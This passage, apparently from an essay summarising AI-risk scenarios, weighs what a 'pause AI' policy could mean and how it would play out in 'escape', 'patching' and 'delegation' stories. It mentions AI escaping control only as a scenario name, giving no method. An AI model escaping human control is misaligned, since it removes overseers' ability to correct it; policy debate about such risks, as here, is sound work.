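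Even "pause AI" means different things in different stories. It could mean that companies stop training larger models, stop improving existing ones, stop all research, or stop putting AI to new uses. Barak finds a pause most attractive as a way to give alignment research time to catch up, which would help in the escape and patching stories. But a pause on new models alone might make companies compete harder for customers before it ends, which could make things worse in the delegation story. If existing models were good enough to replace officials and managers, people would have to limit where they use AI, which a ban on training better models wouldn't do.
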